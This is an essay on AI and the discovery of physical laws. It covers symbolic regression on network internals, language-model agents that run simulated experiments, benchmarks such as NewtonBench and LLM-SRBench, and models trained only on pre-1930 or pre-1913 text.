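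A direct experiment would train a model only on science from before some date, use its probabilities to measure the simplicity of candidate formulas in a search, and test whether the search finds later laws faster. Laws that resemble earlier ones should become easier to find. Laws that needed a new idea, such as general relativity, would be more interesting cases, because the learned measure of simplicity might slow the search down.

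### From a general model to a law

Suppose someone wanted to extract a law from a foundation model that had no built-in place for it. The work would go roughly as follows:

1. Train the model on many systems, and check that it predicts the system of interest in situations where rival rules disagree. If it fails there, a formula fitted to it will copy its mistakes.
2. Find a few quantities inside the model that determine the prediction, as the messages do in a graph network.
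3. Change those quantities and check that the predictions change as they should, to make sure that the model uses them.
4. Record the inputs and outputs of the part of the model that connects these quantities, and run symbolic regression on them.
5. Put the formula in place of that part, refit its constants, and test it on new situations.

Software now handles the fourth step and much of the fifth. SymTorch, a library by Tan and colleagues, records the inputs and outputs of any part of a network, passes them to PySR, and can put the resulting formula back in. The third step is also routine. Nanda and colleagues did it with their five frequencies.

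The second step is missing. A linear probe can find a quantity only if the investigator already knows what to look for. In the modular addition network, experts found the right quantities by hand, but that model had only one layer and one task. Tan and colleagues tried a generic shortcut on three layers of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each layer takes 1,536 inputs, far too many for symbolic regression, so they compressed the inputs to the 32 combinations that varied most, and the outputs to eight. The compression alone raised the model's perplexity from 10.62 to 13.73. Replacing the compressed layers with formulas added only another 0.03. The formulas could therefore imitate the compressed layers, but the 32 combinations were not the ones that mattered most to the model's predictions. No one learned a law from the formulas, because each related one unnamed mixture of activations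 to others.

A method that found the right few quantities by itself would do for a general model what the designer did for the graph network. It might still find nothing in the orbit transformer, where the first step already fails, because that model never had to use Newton's law internally.

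## Language models that search for laws

A network trained on orbits or videos can find a law only if training puts the law into its parameters. A language model instead learns from text how people do science, including how they propose a formula, test it and give it up when the test fails. It can then follow the same steps on a new problem without further training. Its answer is a written equation, so nobody has to extract one from its activations.

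To let a language model search for laws, developers connect it to tools. A program reads the model's output, runs any experiment or Python code it specifies, and adds the results to the model's next input. A model working in such a loop is called an agent.

### From a measurement to a law

Suppose a simulator contains an altered law of gravity. An agent can set two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them, and the simulator returns the force F.

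1. The agent sets all three to 1 and gets F = 6. Newton's law is the obvious first candidate, so it proposes F = 6m₁m₂/r².
2. It moves the masses to r = 4. The candidate predicts 0.375, but the simulator returns 0.75. The force fell by a factor of 8 while the distance grew by a factor of 4, so the exponent is ln 8/ln 4 = 1.5 instead of 2.
3. It goes back to r = 1 and doubles m₁. The force rises from 6 to 9, which gives an exponent of ln 1.5/ln 2, or about 0.585. Doubling m₂ instead has the same effect. The new candidate, F = 6(m₁m₂)^0.585/r^1.5, fits all four measurements.
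4. An exponent of 0.585 is odd enough to be suspicious. Adding the masses would also turn 6 into 9, so the agent writes down a rival, F = 3(m₁ + m₂)/r^1.5.
5. The two formulas agree on everything measured so far, and the agent looks for a case where they differ. With both masses at 10 and r = 1, the first predicts 89 and the second 60. The simulator returns 60.

The model recalled only the first candidate law, which was wrong. The rest came from general methods of investigation, such as varying one quantity at a time and choosing experiments that distinguish between two rival candidates.

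*Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) turns these habits into a fixed procedure. A program varies each input in turn and reports the exponents, a language model proposes up to five formulas, and the program then measures where the formulas disagree most. On laws of medium difficulty, GPT-4.1 used 8.9 measurements per task with this procedure and 43.0 without it. It found the right form 43% of the time with the procedure and 38% without it. Part of the reduction in measurements comes from a cap on how many the program could take at once. Choosing the later measurements at random worked about as well as choosing them by disagreement, so much of the benefit probably came from the systematic first round.

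### Laws that a model cannot recite

A language model asked to find a textbook equation may just remember it. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked a small Llama model to find 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Its errors dropped sharply within the first few attempts, which suggests it was reciting them. They then built 239 problems that are harder to solve from memory. In 111 of them, they solved a known equation for a different variable, as one might turn the formula for a pendulum's period into one for its length. In the other 128, they added an invented term to familiar ones. A chemical reaction might follow the usual −kA², where A is a concentration, plus a made-up kA²/(1 + βA⁴). The best methods of 2025 recovered 31.5% of the rearranged equations and 28.1% of those with invented terms.

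More recent scores depend heavily on what counts as success. *InsightSR* (2026) reports 80% on the rearranged equations, up from an earlier best of 50%, but it counts an answer as right if every prediction is within 10% of the true value, and a formula of the wrong form can pass that test. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) scores equations by their form and reports 10% to 13% for its best method on the problems with invented terms, compared with 5% for the formula-search program PySR. Its judge was a different language model from the one Shojaee and colleagues used, so the drop from 28.1% doesn't mean that methods have got worse.

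*Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (2026) found that a fixed list of formulas, compiled without regard to scientific meaning, already covers a large share of the problems with invented terms. A language model's suggestions made a large difference mainly when the answer had a structure missing from the list. A good score on these problems may therefore reflect a search through stock formulas more than scientific reasoning.

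The agent in these problems receives a finished table of data, but in *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) it runs its own experiments, as in the gravity example. The benchmark has 108 new laws, made by changing operators and exponents in 12 textbook laws, and places each one in three settings. The agent can measure the quantity it needs directly in the simplest setting, but has to work out a force from the motion of a larger system in the hardest. An answer is correct if its form is right, even if the constants are wrong. In November 2026, Yu, Feng and colleagues ran the same tasks on three smaller current models in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026). The table gives the percentage of laws recovered.

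| Model | Easy laws, measured directly | Hard laws in a complex system | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 90.3 | 40.3 | 75.9 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B (2026) | 94.4 | 12.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (2026) | 86.1 | 3.7 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (2026) | 78.7 | 7.4 | 37.7 |

Access to a Python interpreter raised GPT-4.1's score from 5.8% to 18.9%, but it lowered the score of o4-mini, a stronger model, from 47.8% to 45.1%. Zheng and colleagues found that capable models with an interpreter tended to fit the constants of an early guess when they should have kept exploring.

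Yu and colleagues examined 243 of Flash-Lite's attempts to see what went wrong. In 25% the model made claims that its own measurements did not support, and in 16% it kept a hypothesis after acknowledging evidence against it. They then had the model keep a running record of its hypotheses, the evidence for and against each, and its confidence in them. Unsupported claims fell to 20%, failures to drop a contradicted hypothesis fell to 10%, and the share of laws recovered rose from 46.6% to 60.9%. The record contains no physics, but it is a part of scientific method that the designers had to add because the model had not reliably learned it from text.

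### The strongest models in stranger worlds

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on 118 problems from current research. Each problem has a simulator that obeys a published formula with new terms added. GPT-6, the best of 14 models, recovered the complete hidden law in 42% of cases, while GPT-4o-mini recovered it in none.

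They also measured how much memory contributed by having the models write each published formula from only the names of its variables. For formulas that every model could write this way, the models found the published part of the hidden law 92% of the time, compared with 61% for formulas that none could write. In both groups, the models recovered the complete law, including the new terms, in only 12% to 13% of cases. For the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light fades as it passes through a substance, all 14 models found the published form but none found the complete law.

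In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) moved further from textbook physics by simulating 22 worlds with unfamiliar laws, such as forces that change over time, or with particles that the agent cannot see. The agent launches test particles, watches where they go, and submits a program that predicts their motion and an explanation in words. It passes only if both are right. The best of 11 models passed about half of the worlds. The models consistently failed where something was hidden, the situation Le Verrier faced when an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations.

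In all of these tests, the agent knows that there is a law to find. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did not tell the agents this. They placed them in a simulated room of balls and boxes where one law of physics differed from ours, and asked them only to explore. GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law in 16.7% of its attempts, and 11 other models never did.

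In one room, a constant force drives a red ball north, and pushing any object briefly suspends the force. While holding a blue ball, Astra saw the red ball start moving, postponed its planned test, and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw much the same thing but carried on with its plan.

When Yang and colleagues told Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue, its success rate rose only to 28.6%, so failure to notice an anomaly was only part of the problem. Its experiments supported what it reported in nearly every attempt, but it tended to stop at a statement that was true but incomplete. For example, it established that red balls attract each other without finding how the attraction depends on distance. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help, since Astra usually stopped after about 40.

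### Finding the concepts as well

An agent in NewtonBench starts with the information that the force may depend on two masses and a distance. In *AI-Newton*, Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) built a system that has to find concepts such as mass for itself. It is a search program, with no language model, that uses a small neural network to help choose which concepts to combine. Its data came from 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes, and included measurement errors. It was given positions, lengths and times, but not mass, energy or force.

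The program defined velocity as the rate at which position changes. To define mass, it hung a ball from a spring and recorded how far the spring stretched, which measures gravitational mass. In other runs it used the frequency of a ball oscillating on a spring, which measures inertial mass. It could detect that the two measures agree.

Energy came in stages. When balls collide without losing energy, the sum of mv² over all the balls stays constant, and the program gave that sum a name. For a ball on a spring the sum changes, so the program tried adding simple terms until the total was constant again:

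mv² + kx² = constant

where k is the spring's stiffness and x is how far it has stretched. Experiments with gravity called for further terms of the same kind. The result is twice the energy in a textbook, which is only a difference of convention. In a similar way, the program reached Newton's second law and the law of gravitation. On average it found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws.

Fang and colleagues describe this as discovery without prior physical knowledge, which claims too much. They told the program what kinds of object exist and what to record about each one, and limited it to arithmetic, powers and derivatives. They also supplied templates for concepts, including a fixed property of an object that a standard experiment can measure, which fits mass, and a quantity summed over all objects, which fits total energy. A general law could state only that some quantity stays constant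 or is zero. The program also treated anything conserved in one experiment as worth trying in others. These choices do not include an inverse-square law, but separate objects with fixed properties and conserved totals already make up much of the outline of classical mechanics.

### Deriving consequences and finding laws

Language models are now very good at working out what known laws imply. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert at most about a day. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and to its own code, got 49 right at an average cost of less than $3. Without the web it got 46, so its parameters must contain much of the physics literature. Several of its answers looked wrong until the specialists found errors in their own solutions.

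Most of these problems give equations and ask for a consequence. In one, a fluid flows over a flat plate, and the agent has to solve the equations of motion and measure the patterns that develop. The only problem that Astra missed, which no other model solved either, gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it. Finding a law also means going from the behaviour to the equation, as Newton did with Kepler's ellipses. A single problem is weak evidence, though, and Chandra and colleagues admit that its solution involves some play on the wording.

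The same distinction applies to the major AI results of 2026. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes problem among the open mathematical questions that agents have solved. OpenAI's proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down after a finite time, which is a deep fact about equations that physicists already had. In theoretical physics, Chandra and colleagues report no notable breakthrough by an autonomous agent. They argue that a well-defined calculation comes late in research, after someone has built a theory and picked a question worth asking. In their experience, agents are poor at changing direction and, when asked for new problems, dwell on details that a physicist would find uninteresting.

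Agents have found new formulas that fit better than the published ones. Huang and colleagues also gave their models real measurements from the same 118 problems. On problems where no model could recite the published formula, GPT-6 clearly beat it on held-back data 59% of the time. Some of these formulas cannot be laws. In a nuclear-physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also the more scientifically valid only 54% of the time, counting ties as half, which is close to chance. *EurekaBench* (2026) similarly found that the best agents were close to human scientists in predictive accuracy but far behind them in scientific insight.

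Perhaps the clearest success concerns neural network training. *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* describes an agent that writes and revises formulas for neural scaling laws. Its formulas extrapolated more accurately than researchers' established ones. They are useful new regularities, but like Kepler's laws, they came without a deeper theory to explain them.

### Structure that arrives through text

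Supporters of scaling can claim much of this progress. Nobody built gravity, symmetry or a list of operators into GPT-6, and an agent relies on search and learning, the two methods Sutton recommends. GPT-6 scored an average of 72 out of 100 for recovering hidden structure in Huang and colleagues' simulators, up from 58 for GPT-5.5, while the score for fitting real data barely changed. The two models differ in more than size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

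Supporters of built-in structure can answer that the structure came in with the training text. The model has learned from it which variables matter in each field, which operators are common, and that an exponent of 0.585 is suspicious. I think both sides are right, because the method is general but its knowledge of mathematics and physics comes from that text. Training on text is an easy way for a designer to supply structure, since the same text serves every science.

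Inherited structure is a drawback when the truth is unfamiliar. Cranmer, in *Relativity wasn't in the training set*, observes that a formula search works best with the operators common in its field, such as the dilogarithm (a special function) in particle physics, which would be out of place in biology. A language model learns such conventions from the text it reads. It also acquires a bias toward the familiar, which can count against a new idea, as astronomers' old preference for circles did. Huang and colleagues' models had difficulty with new terms, as one would expect from such a bias.

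A more direct test is to train a model only on text written before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. The model has to be trained from scratch because telling a current model to forget what came later does not reliably work, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Several such models now exist. One of the largest, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model of 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens. Its 1913 cut-off is eight years after special relativity and two years before Einstein completed general relativity. They report reasonable results on language understanding and built a test of 2,344 historical events to check what the model knows and whether later knowledge has leaked in. No such model has been shown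 to arrive at relativity.

A failure at this scale would not prove much, because a model trained on too little text may never learn to do science. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as Talkie. Present-day facts in the training text could also produce a false success. Modern software for reading scanned pages can insert such facts into old text, so Talkie's developers used older character-recognition methods.

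Examiners would also have to decide what counts as success. Hendrik Lorentz had published the transformations central to special relativity by 1904. As Wiemann and colleagues point out, Einstein's advance was to see that they follow from one principle, that the speed of light is the same for every observer. A model that had read everything up to 1904 could recall the formulas, so the examiners would have to look for the principle without revealing it in the question.

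Even a model that found the principle would have learned calculus and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism from its training text, as Einstein did from his teachers and books. Its success would be strong evidence that a general learner can extend human physics, but much weaker evidence that it could have found physics from raw observations. Developers also can't keep adding data to this experiment, because the amount of text written before 1905 is fixed.
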